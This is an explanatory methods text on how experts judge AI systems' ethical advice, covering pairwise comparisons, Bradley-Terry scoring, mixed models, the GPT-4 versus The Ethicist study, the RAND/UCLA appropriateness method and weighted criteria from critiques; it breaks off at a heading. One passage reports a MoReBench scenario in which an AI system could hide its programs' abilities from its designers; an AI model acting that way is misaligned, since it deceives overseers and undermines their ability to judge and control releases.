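Some researchers make experts choose one response, while others let them declare a tie. Forcing a choice produces an answer for every comparison, but some of those answers will be nearly random. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that people can be undecided for two different reasons. They may be indifferent, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or torn, as when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers. A forced choice records both as an ordinary preference.

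Flanigan and Si also looked at transcripts of 20 interviews in which people decided who should get a kidney, with three choices each. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging, self-correction or open statements of difficulty, in 18 of the 20. An expert who can see why the nurse should report at once, and also why she should give her colleague a day, may well be torn in the same way. A single "tie" button would still group that expert with one who thinks the choice trivial, so there is a case for a separate button for each.

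Ties can be very common when people compare responses on ethics. In Petrova and colleagues' study, lay people chatted with two models at once and then compared them. They called a tie in 10% of comparisons on the overall winner and in 65% on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". However, they chose their own topics, and many of the conversations may have raised no ethical issue. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws depend more on the question people ask, such as how easy it is, than on how closely matched the two models are. So a scenario that produces many ties may be too easy.

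An expert may also have no basis for an opinion. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine let their four medical experts abstain when a pair was outside their field, which keeps "I can't judge this" separate from "these are equally good".

A choice between two responses also doesn't record how strongly each expert prefers one. Suppose that nine experts find Response A slightly clearer, while three think it dangerous because it never tells the nurse to have the patient checked. Response A wins 9–3. If the experts could also answer "slightly better" or "much better", the researchers would at least see that something was wrong. It is less clear how to add up such answers, because nobody knows how many "slightly better" answers should equal one "much better", and experts may use different labels for the same strength of preference.

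Asking experts for a sentence of explanation would reveal the problem more directly, but they often skip it when it is optional. The seven readers of the short stories wrote 112 comments on 420 judged pairs. Those comments suggested that the readers disagreed mostly because they valued different things, such as clarity or emotional immediacy, rather than because some had missed something.

### From choices to scores

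The usual way to turn many choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), Zermelo proposed it first, in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each response i has a score s_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

If the scores are equal, experts have a 50% probability of choosing either response. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore fix one score at 0, as Kilov and colleagues did with the score for their lay writers.

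Suppose that 9 of 12 experts prefer Response A to Response B. The odds in favour of A are 9 to 3, or 3, and the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3 = 1.10. Its standard error is √(1/9 + 1/3) = 0.67. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.21 to 2.41, which corresponds to between 45% and 92% of experts preferring A. The interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with a tie. If all 12 experts chose by tossing a coin, they would split 9–3 or more unevenly about 15% of the time.

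The model can also predict the result of a comparison that no expert has made. If 8 of 12 experts prefer B to a Response C, the odds are 2 to 1. The model multiplies these by the 3 to 1 odds of A beating B, and predicts that A would beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Researchers can therefore rank many AI systems after testing only some of the pairs.

The basic model does not allow for ties. Suppose 6 experts choose A, 2 choose B and 4 call a tie. If the researchers drop the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes. If they count each tie as half a win for each response, as *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) does, A gets 8 out of 12, or 67%. This result looks the same as an 8–4 split without any ties.

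A model can also include ties directly. *EmoPrefer* (2025) writes θ for exp(s) and gives ties their own strength β, so the chance of a tie is β/(θ_A + θ_B + β). In the example, the strengths of A, B and a tie would be in the ratio 3 : 1 : 2. Because β is fixed, however, two equally strong responses tie less often than two equally weak ones. Davidson's 1970 model, described in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), avoids this by making the strength of a tie proportional to √(θ_A × θ_B).

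### When one expert judges many pairs

These calculations assume that the judgements are independent, and in most panel studies they aren't. Suppose the same 12 experts each judge ten scenarios, and A's author wins 90 of the 120 comparisons. The log-odds are still 1.10, but the formula now gives a standard error of √(1/90 + 1/30) = 0.21 and an interval of 0.69 to 1.51, well above the 0 that would indicate a tie.

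Now suppose that nine of the experts chose A's author every time and three never did, perhaps because the nine like a warm tone and the three dislike it. The researchers would learn almost nothing more about which author the profession prefers from ten scenarios per expert than from one, so the correct standard error is still 0.67.

Real experts are less rigid than that. A common correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of judgements per expert and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same expert. With ten judgements per expert and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by two thirds, to 0.35.

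Judgements of the same scenario aren't independent, because they all concern the same two responses. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, which used 34 anaesthesia questions, notes that comparing one model answer with three experts' answers doesn't give three independent observations of the model.

A mixed model deals with both problems at once. For a choice between an AI's advice and a person's, it might say that

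log-odds that expert e picks the AI on scenario k = b + u_e + v_k.

Here b is the overall preference, u_e is how much more than average expert e leans towards the AI, and v_k is how much better than usual the AI did on scenario k. The analysis estimates how much the u's and v's vary. The interval around b is wider when they vary more and when there are fewer experts and scenarios. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that if researchers leave out the v's, their conclusions may hold only for the items they used.

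Whether an analysis treats judgements as independent can change its conclusion. In the short-story study *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in 60% of 140 judgements. Treating those judgements as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68%, which favours GPT-5. The study's mixed model gave a wider interval of 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50% and so doesn't clearly favour either model.

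A simpler alternative is to resample people, keeping all of each person's answers together. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 people each looked at ten pairs of characters and judged from their past actions who was morally better. A computer then drew 25 of these people at random, with repeats allowed, 100,000 times. The spread of the results gives an interval that allows for personal leanings. Because the ten pairs stay the same in every draw, the interval covers other people judging those pairs, but not other pairs.

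### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The Bradley-Terry model places all the responses on a single scale, but sometimes they don't fit on one. Suppose the nurse gets a third piece of advice, Response C, which is to tell the ward manager tonight that there has been an error but not who made it. Three experts rank the responses.

- The first wants the hospital to have the full facts, as soon as possible. She ranks A (report him now) above B (give him a day), and B above C, which leaves out the name.
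- The second wants the colleague to own up. He ranks B first, then C, which at least protects the man's name, then A.
- The third wants the patient checked tonight with as little harm to the colleague as possible. She ranks C first, then A, then B.

Each of the three experts ranks the responses consistently, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is known as the Condorcet paradox. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although the actual split was 67–33. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the experts had no preferences.

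More votes from the same sorts of expert wouldn't help. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, a single score can represent a group's preferences only when they contain no such cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which is about models' preferences, notes that researchers typically treat cycles as noise around one true ranking, although pooling several individually consistent rankings can also produce them.

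Still, some cycles are noise. If three responses are equally good and a coin toss decides each of the three contests, a cycle will appear a quarter of the time. A cycle in a panel of five is therefore weak evidence. Researchers can publish the vote for every pair next to the scores, so readers can see whether a cycle has margins of 3–2 or 40–10.

### GPT-4 against the Ethicist

The best-known expert comparison of ethical advice is a pilot study from September and October 2023. It compared advice from GPT-4, which has since been replaced, with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The working paper *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) first reported the study. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reanalysed it alongside a larger experiment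 that tested whether knowing the source changes lay people's choice.

The researchers took all 20 dilemmas that the column published from May to August 2023, after OpenAI had trained GPT-4. In one, a man married for ten years has never told his spouse, a hard-working doctor, that he lives on a trust fund paying $25,000 a month. In others, a woman has resold Taylor Swift tickets at a large markup, and a volunteer wonders whether to tell a 100-year-old woman that she is about to lose her home. GPT-4 wrote one answer to each. The researchers included a sample of Appiah's writing in the prompt, and kept revising the prompt until the answers matched his in length and layout (GPT-4's averaged 323 words and his averaged 343). On the trust fund, GPT-4 pointed out that the spouse might have chosen to work less if they had known about the money, and leaned towards telling them.

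For the expert panel, the researchers approached 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, mainly through their personal networks, and offered them $250 each. Seventeen of the 18 took part. The other judges were lay people from Prolific and MBA students at the Wharton School, where Terwiesch teaches. The researchers didn't tell any of the judges who or what had written the advice, but some experts and students emailed afterwards to say they had suspected AI. Almost all the experts who emailed said it was hard to tell which answers came from AI.

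In each group, some judges saw one piece of advice at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. The rest saw both pieces in random order and had to choose the more useful one.

| Judges | Average rating, Appiah | Average rating, GPT-4 | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60.2%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51.3%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55.5%) |

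The lay people rated the two sources almost the same but chose GPT-4's advice 60% of the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a choice rate measures how often people preferred the advice, not how much better they thought it was. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study also often preferred an answer that they had scored no higher. Different people did the rating and the choosing, so the groups may also have differed a little.

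The word "useful" is vague. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that it could mean actionable or compassionate, among other things, and that the question may have confused the judges. A pastor might well find a kind answer useful, while a philosopher might want an answer that draws a distinction the reader has missed.

### Why 55.5% shows neither superiority nor equality

The experts chose GPT-4's response in 61 of 110 judgements, which came from 11 people judging about ten dilemmas each (the working paper counts 12 people). If all 110 judgements had been independent, the odds in favour of GPT-4 would be 61/49 = 1.24, with a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 1.81. The mixed model in Meincke and colleagues' article, which allows for differences between experts and between dilemmas, gives odds of 1.23 with an interval of 0.51 to 3.00. The width of that interval suggests that the 110 judgements carried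 about as much information as 20 independent ones.

Odds of 0.51 mean that experts would pick GPT-4's advice 34% of the time, and odds of 3.00 mean 75%. The study therefore doesn't show that experts prefer GPT-4 or that they find the two equal, because a panel that favoured Appiah by nearly two to one, or GPT-4 by three to one, could easily have produced the same data. Meincke and colleagues write that their work established that experts judge the two kinds of advice equally valuable, but that claim is stronger than the expert data can support.

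The experts' ratings don't support the claim either. Six experts gave 60 ratings. If about half went to each source, the gap of 0.02 points has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points either way, even before allowing for repeated judgements. Pooling all three groups gives better evidence of near-equality, with an interval from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's, but lay people and students supplied 751 of those 811 ratings.

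To show that two sources are about equal, researchers have to say in advance how small a difference they would ignore, then collect enough judgements to rule out anything larger. If they would treat any share of the votes between 45% and 55% as about equal, they need nearly 400 independent judgements for the confidence interval to fit inside that range, even if the votes split exactly evenly.

Detecting a small preference takes even more judgements. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) gives a rule of thumb for a 90% chance of detecting a real preference. It requires about 2.63/δ² independent judgements, where δ is the difference between 50% and the true share of experts who prefer the response, written as a decimal. That is 42 judgements if the true share is 75%, and nearly 900 if it is 55.5%. Lee advises calling a study with too few judgements underpowered instead of reading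 its result as a draw.

An overall figure near 50% can also arise in different ways. The experts may have been split on almost every dilemma, or nearly all of them may have preferred GPT-4 on 11 dilemmas and Appiah on the other nine, which would also give about 55%. The difference matters to someone who wants advice on a particular problem, such as a trust fund, but the pilot had only five or six expert judgements per dilemma, too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

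### What a preference leaves out

A preference between two responses doesn't show whether either is good. If both responses tell the nurse to keep the error secret, all 12 experts might pick the politer one. More comparisons between these two responses can't show that both are bad, because adding the same number to every Bradley-Terry score changes none of the model's predictions.

Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two unnamed models, lets voters reject both answers with a "both are bad" button. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. About 17% of the votes were for "both are bad". In 14 pairs that came up often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that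 named a winner stayed flat. People had become harder to please, but their choices between the two answers didn't show it. That stability is useful for ranking models over time, but it also means a ranking can stay the same while most users come to find every model on it unacceptable.

Doctors' preferences can hide serious faults too. In Elhassan and colleagues' study, the model that clinicians liked best, GPT-OSS-120B, got a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked near the bottom, failed in 6.8%. The models answered different mixtures of questions, so this doesn't prove that Llama was safer.

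Comparisons also miss faults that appear only across several scenarios. Suppose a model tells one nurse to report a tired porter at once, and tells another to give a tired consultant a day to own up. An expert who sees only one of these cases may find the advice reasonable, and won't notice that the model is harder on the porter. Flanigan and Si prove that concerns of this kind, such as treating like cases alike, sometimes cannot be detected from a person's choices about single cases, however many choices the researchers collect.

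Researchers can fix part of this with little extra work by asking the expert, after the choice between A and B, whether the nurse could safely follow each response. For the two responses that tell her to keep the secret, the expert would answer no both times, whichever one they had chosen.

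## Rating how appropriate a response is

An expert who judges whether the nurse could safely follow a response is already rating its appropriateness on a two-point scale. Researchers who want more detail have to define "appropriate", choose a scale, and decide how to combine several experts' ratings into one verdict.

### What "appropriate" can mean

Response B tells the nurse to give her colleague a day to report his own drug error. Suppose the hospital requires staff to report errors by the end of the shift, and three experts rate how appropriate B is from 1 to 9. The first takes "appropriate" to mean ethically permissible and gives B a 7, because a decent nurse could act that way if the patient is safe. The second takes it to mean within professional standards and gives B a 2, because waiting breaks the rule. The third takes it to mean the best advice available and gives B a 5, because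 she would rather the two nurses went to the ward manager together tonight.

The three experts may agree on every fact and every ethical point, yet their ratings look like a moral dispute. A sentence in the instructions defining "appropriate" could have prevented this. The best definition depends on the study. "Permissible" suits a search for harmful advice, "within professional standards" suits a hospital deciding whether staff may use a model, and "best available" suits a comparison with a good human adviser.

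Professional standards also differ from place to place. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) judged eight models' answers about reproductive ethics against Chinese ethical regulations. The same answers might do better or worse in a country with different rules.

Whether a response is appropriate also depends on when it is made. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) had 29 models rate mental health interventions from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent), and instructed them to judge whether each was appropriate as a first step, not whether it might ever be appropriate. Human experts need the same instruction. For example, writing to the nursing regulator may be appropriate next month if the hospital does nothing, but it is not an appropriate first step tonight.

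Some instructions make the expert's own opinion the standard. *Evaluating the Appropriateness, Consistency, and Readability of ChatGPT in Critical Care Recommendations*, which tested ChatGPT in June 2023, required a "mostly appropriate" response to align with both the guidelines and the reviewer's recommendations. That may do little harm where guidelines settle most questions, but in ethics an expert who favours one answer would have to mark down even the best case for another. If the instructions asked whether a conscientious colleague could give this advice, she could approve advice she wouldn't give herself.

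### Points and labels

Scales vary in length. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists rated each quality on a three-point scale (disagree, unsure, agree). Longer scales can record finer differences, but only if experts use the extra points consistently. In *CQA-EVAL* (2025), Bologna, Pan and colleagues had physicians rate medical answers on a five-point scale, then merged the points into three because distinctions such as "agree" against "partially agree" mostly added variability.

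Experts can interpret a bare "4 out of 5" differently, so many researchers label every point on the scale. But a label can combine qualities that don't always occur together. The scale in *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* (2026) runs from clinically dangerous advice to advice that is fully correct and safe. If an ethics panel used a similar scale to rate a response that only told the nurse to follow her conscience, each expert would have to decide whether it matters more that the advice isn't dangerous or that it doesn't help her.

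Experts also have habits that affect their ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists several that researchers have documented for decades, including severity (marking everything low) and central tendency (avoiding the ends of the scale). If every expert rates every response, a severe expert lowers all the models' scores by about the same amount, so the models can still be compared. The scores are harder to interpret, because a response that gets 3.8 from a strict panel may be better than one that gets 4.3 from a lenient panel. Researchers could include a few deliberately bad responses, such as advice to alter the patient's chart, because 3.8 is a poor score from a panel that gives those a 3.

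### When one impression colours every rating

In many studies, experts separately rate qualities such as clarity, depth and practicality. This works only if they can judge each quality independently of the others. The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on judgements of particular qualities, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. An expert who likes a response's kind tone may also rate its reasoning more highly than she would rate the same reasoning in a colder tone.

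In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people rated 200 pieces of AI-written feedback for students on several qualities, and their ratings of some qualities were correlated. An LLM judge's ratings of 2,000 pieces showed almost no correlation between most pairs of qualities. The correlations in the human ratings may come from a halo effect, but it may also be that feedback that is good in one way tends to be good in others.

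Comparing ratings across experts can help show whether an expert's overall impression of a response affects her ratings of its separate qualities. Suppose one expert's ratings for kindness have a correlation of 0.7 with her own ratings for soundness, but only 0.3 with a second expert's ratings for soundness. If kind responses were sounder, the second expert should have rated them as sounder too, so much of the gap probably comes from the first expert's overall impression. Researchers can avoid this problem by having different experts rate different qualities, but that requires a larger panel.

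A single rating for appropriateness also doesn't explain why an answer scored low. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* (2026), ten anaesthesiologists used a five-point scale to rate three chatbots' answers to 30 questions about sedation. Gemini averaged 4.73, Copilot 4.01 and ChatGPT 2.89. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's low score may partly reflect shorter or less detailed answers, but the score doesn't show whether those answers left out something the patient needed or only looked less thorough.

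### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

The most developed procedure for rating appropriateness comes from medicine. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to know how often doctors performed unnecessary operations and how often they failed to perform necessary ones. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient, so the researchers combined trial evidence with expert judgement. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps.

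The researchers first review the evidence and write a list of patient descriptions, detailed enough that all the experts picture the same sort of patient. They then recruit a panel, traditionally of nine, though seven to 15 can work. Each panellist privately rates the procedure for each kind of patient from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 can mean the two are about equal or the panellist can't judge. The panellists are told to ignore cost and to imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital. They later meet, discuss their ratings and rate again, with no pressure to agree.

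The final verdict depends on the median, which is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order:

- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.
- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.

By the usual definition, a panel of nine disagrees when at least three members rate a response from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9.

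Suppose nine experts give Response B ratings of 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is the fifth rating, 7, which would make B appropriate. But three ratings are in the bottom third of the scale and five are in the top third, so the experts disagree and B counts as uncertain.

An average would hide this split. The nine ratings average 5.8, but so do 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, from a panel in which nobody feels strongly. The RAND/UCLA rule also classes both sets of ratings as "uncertain", for different reasons. Penn Medicine's *Appropriateness rating*, which draws on the method, labels split ratings separately as "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)".

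### A second test for disagreement

Counting the ratings at each end works best when the panel's size is a multiple of three. Researchers in Madrid therefore developed a test for panels of any size, the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry. It compares the spread of the middle ratings with a limit. If P30 and P70 are the 30th and 70th percentiles, the panel disagrees when

P70 − P30 > 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − (P30 + P70)/2|.

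The last part of the formula measures how far the centre of the middle ratings is from 5, the midpoint of the scale. The limit is lowest when these ratings are centred on 5, because a wide spread around 5 puts experts on opposite sides of the midpoint, while the same spread around 7 falls mostly on one side.

In the example, the 30th percentile lies 40% of the way from the third rating (3) to the fourth (5), which is 3.8. The 70th percentile lies 60% of the way from the sixth (7) to the seventh (8), which is 7.6. The range is 7.6 − 3.8 = 3.8. Its centre is 5.7, which is 0.7 from the centre of the scale, so the limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 3.4. The range exceeds this limit, so the panel also disagrees by this test.

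However, a one-point change in a single rating could change this verdict. If one of the experts who gave a 3 had given a 4, only two ratings would be in the bottom third, the range would fall to 3.2 and the limit would rise to 3.85. Response B would then be rated appropriate instead of uncertain under both tests. Publishing all nine ratings lets readers see how close the result was.

The two tests can also conflict. Fitch and colleagues give an example with 12 panellists, of whom eight rate a procedure from 1 to 3 and four rate it 7 or 8. This counts as disagreement under the counting rule, so the procedure is classed as uncertain. It doesn't under the percentile test, because the range of 3.5 is below the limit of 3.78, so the procedure is classed as inappropriate. The manual favours the percentile test in such cases because two thirds of the panel are at the low end. For ethical advice,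 the counting rule seems safer. If the four dissenters were all the nurses on the panel, a verdict of "inappropriate" would hide the split between the nurses and the other panellists. Researchers should choose the test before they see the ratings.

### From operations to ethical advice

Later trials can check a medical panel's ratings. In 1984, a panel rated an operation that clears a blocked artery in the neck, which had been tested in only one randomised trial. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 kinds of patient and refuted none. No trial could show whether the nurse should have waited a day.

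The method may also be less reliable in ethics. In one test, three separate panels rated the same lists of patients. Their agreement was good for heart procedures that restore blood flow but less than adequate for hysterectomy. Fitch and colleagues conjecture that the method works best where the evidence is solid and the outcomes are fairly objective, and many ethical dilemmas have neither.

The definition of "appropriate" causes another problem. In the manual, a procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its harms by a wide enough margin. An ethics study that copied this definition would ask experts to judge advice only by its consequences. Some ethicists think a lie can be wrong even when it does more good than harm, and they would have to set that view aside or ignore the instructions.

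The choice of panel matters in medicine too. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors do, so the manual recommends mixing specialties. Coulter (2019), a RAND researcher, complained that the process left out patients' views. That omission would be more serious in ethics, where it often matters how much a person minds the risk they bear.

The method's distinction between appropriate and necessary care would also work well for ethical advice. Panellists separately rate whether a procedure is necessary, meaning that it would be improper not to offer it. In advice to the nurse, mentioning the hospital's counselling service might be appropriate, but telling her to have the patient checked is necessary.

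Researchers have adapted the method to AI advice, though the advice was medical. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, from 1 to 9. For actions that were appropriate or inappropriate, all three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. An LLM judge then checked which actions each model had recommended. The physicians didn't have to read the models' advice, so researchers can use their ratings to score any number of models.

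Across the models and clinical AI tools tested, up to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The share of omissions depends partly on the scoring, because Wu and colleagues counted leaving out any action rated 7 or higher as a harm, whereas in the original method an action can be appropriate without being necessary.

An ethics panel could rate possible actions in the same way: reporting tonight, having the patient checked, speaking to the colleague first, or saying nothing. But speaking to the colleague first may be fine if a doctor is already on the way to the patient, and reckless otherwise. Wu and colleagues let their experts mark links between actions, but acknowledge that these links simplify the dependencies in real care.

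In *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2026) had five neurologists rate automated advice based on a tablet test for cognitive impairment. The study came from the company that makes the test. Seven of the nine decision pathways had medians of 7 or 8, and the other two had medians of 6 and 5. A pathway counted as appropriate if its median was at least 7, and agreement was reported separately. A pathway rated 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 would therefore count as appropriate.

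Nobody seems to have used the full method on an AI system's ethical advice. The studies of such advice have used simpler scales.

### Six ethicists and eight cases

An early example is *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics* (Balas and colleagues, 2024), in which six ethicists rated responses by GPT-4, a model since replaced, to eight medical ethics cases. They scored the responses out of 5 on six measures. GPT-4 averaged 4.7 for technical clarity and 4.4 for non-technical clarity, but 3.8 for both depth and acceptability. The other two measures were relevance and reasoning.

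The overall average was 4.1, but it would be about 3.9 without the two clarity scores. Acceptability, the measure closest to appropriateness, tied for the lowest score at 3.8. Agreement among the ethicists was only poor to moderate, with a coefficient of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. They rated only GPT-4's responses, so it is unknown whether a hospital ethicist's advice would have scored higher.

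Their comments explain some of the lost marks. GPT-4 identified the main ethical issues but misapplied some principles. In *From bytes to bedside exploring AI in medical ethics* (2023), Balas wrote that it sometimes treated a person's emotional state as if it determined whether they could make decisions. This is a serious mistake because a frightened patient may still be capable of deciding to refuse treatment. A published reply, *Large language models in medical ethics* (Ferrario and Biller-Andorno, 2024), called such models "useful but not expert".

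### A score of 4.49 that leaves out ethics

*Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with more cases but fewer experts. In May 2024, the researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, also since replaced, on ten kinds of dilemma, with four or five cases of each. When asked directly, GPT-4 failed to give usable advice nearly half the time, so they reworked the prompt until it did. One clinician and one ethicist rated the responses from 1 to 5 and reviewed a case together only if their scores differed by more than two points, so a 2 and a 4 would have been averaged to a 3 without discussion.

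The average score was 4.49. By topic, it ranged from 3.82 for abortion and surrogacy to 4.75 for physical disability, though the differences between topics could be due to chance. The four qualities rated were relevance (4.73), succinctness (4.89), practicability (4.19) and clarity (4.16). None of these measures whether the advice is ethical, so unethical advice such as "Tell nobody, and correct the chart before the morning round" could score well on all four.

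Xiong and colleagues checked the ethics separately, with two yes-or-no questions for each of four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's choices), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. A response satisfied a principle only if both answers were yes, and a case passed only if its response satisfied all four. They report 86% consistency overall, which is the average of the rates for the four principles (89%, 82%, 87% and 86%), not the share of cases that passed. That share can be at most 82%, because only 82% of responses satisfied non-maleficence.

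The all-four rule is also hard to apply to dilemmas, because the principles often conflict. Xiong and colleagues give the example of isolating an infectious patient by force. Any answer that protects other people restricts the patient's autonomy, so a panel that applied the rule strictly might fail every possible response.

### Whole answers or single sentences

Experts can rate a response as a whole or one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues compared the two formats using 100 real patients' medical questions, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Three physicians from a pool of six judged each answer in both formats. They rated whether it was correct, was relevant to the question and communicated the risks. The table shows how much the physicians agreed, measured by a form of kappa. The sentence-level figures depend on which of two methods the researchers used to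 convert the ratings, so each cell gives both results.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Which format worked better depended on the quality being rated. A physician can check a sentence about a drug dose by itself, but often needs the surrounding sentences to judge relevance. Neither format worked well for rating risks, probably because the physicians had to notice what an answer left out.

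The format also changed how the physicians' answers compared with the models'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged each sentence separately. GPT-4 scored 0.92 and 0.98, and Llama scored 0.93 both ways. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers mistook length for quality. If so, whole-answer ratings may favour models that write long answers.

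Rating six sentences took the physicians almost twice as long as rating a whole answer (460 seconds compared with 239). Rating three sentences gave similar results in about half the time. Rating only three would be risky for ethical advice, because the skipped sentences might include the one that tells the nurse to keep the secret.

Nobody has run the same comparison on ethical advice, but the results suggest a mixed format. Experts could check statements about law and hospital rules sentence by sentence, and rate the recommendation as a whole. They need the whole response to judge "Give him a day", because it's much worse advice if the response never tells the nurse to have the patient checked. To catch omissions like that one, Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks, so that experts know what to look for before they start reading.

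## Written critiques and scoring criteria made by experts

A checklist has to come from somewhere, and experts' written critiques are a good source.

### What a critique adds to a score

Suppose a longer version of Response B reads: "Tell your colleague that he has until tomorrow evening to report the error himself. Nobody was hurt, so waiting a day can't hurt anyone either. The hospital sets no deadline for reports." A ward sister and a philosopher both rate it 2 out of 5 and explain why.

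The ward sister writes: "It never tells her to get the patient checked. It's also wrong about the deadline, because we have to report by the end of the shift."

The philosopher writes: "The error did no harm, but that doesn't make a day's delay safe. He's exhausted and may be giving out drugs tonight. I do like that he gets the chance to own up."

The ward sister and the philosopher gave the same score but raised different objections. The ward sister found that the advice left out the patient and got the deadline wrong, while the philosopher found a bad inference. Adding a sentence about the patient and correcting the deadline would fix the first two problems. Fixing the inference may change the advice, since it is hard to recommend waiting a day if the colleague is still giving out drugs.

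Real models make similar mistakes. *MoReBench* describes a scenario in which an AI system could hide the abilities of its counselling programs from its designers, so that the designers would feel comfortable releasing the programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning discussed the designers at length but left out the patients who would rely on the programs. In another scenario, chess students had come to depend on an AI tutor's suggestions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning covered everyone involved but never linked that dependence to worse tournament results.

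### Sorting critiques into categories

To count the faults identified in hundreds of critiques, researchers usually split each critique into single points and give each point a category from a list with written definitions. This is called coding. A second person codes the same critiques without seeing the first person's labels. Where their labels differ, the two discuss the case and tighten the definitions.

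Some points fit two categories. For example, "He may be giving out drugs tonight" is both a consideration the response left out and the reason the inference fails. The definitions need a rule for such cases, or the counts will depend on who did the coding.

The number of experts who write a criticism may also understate how many agree with it. If four out of ten experts write that nobody checked the patient, the other six may have missed the omission or thought another fault was more important to mention. Researchers can find out by showing the criticism to all ten and asking whether they agree.

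### Turning two critiques into weighted criteria

Each point can also become a criterion for judging other responses, with a positive weight if it describes something a good response should do and a negative weight if it describes something to avoid.

| Point in the critique | Category | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient needs a check | Missing consideration | Tells her to make sure someone checks the patient tonight | +3 |
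| He may be giving out drugs | Missing consideration | Considers whether the colleague is fit to keep working | +3 |
| The deadline is wrong | Wrong fact | States that the hospital has no deadline for reports | −2 |
| No harm so far doesn't make waiting safe | Bad inference | Treats the lack of harm as proof that waiting is safe | −2 |
| He gets to own up | Strength | Gives the colleague a chance to report the error himself | +1 |

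A simple way to score a response is to divide the weight of the criteria it handles correctly by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. The total here is 11. The longer Response B earns only the last point, so it scores 1/11, or 9%. A model that refused to answer would score 4/11, or 36%, because it would avoid both negative criteria.

The last criterion rewards Response B's approach, so advice to report at once would lose a point however well it was argued. "Considers how reporting will affect the colleague" would be fairer to both sides but easier to satisfy, since a response could pass just by saying that he will be upset.

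### Fifty-three experts and 23,018 criteria

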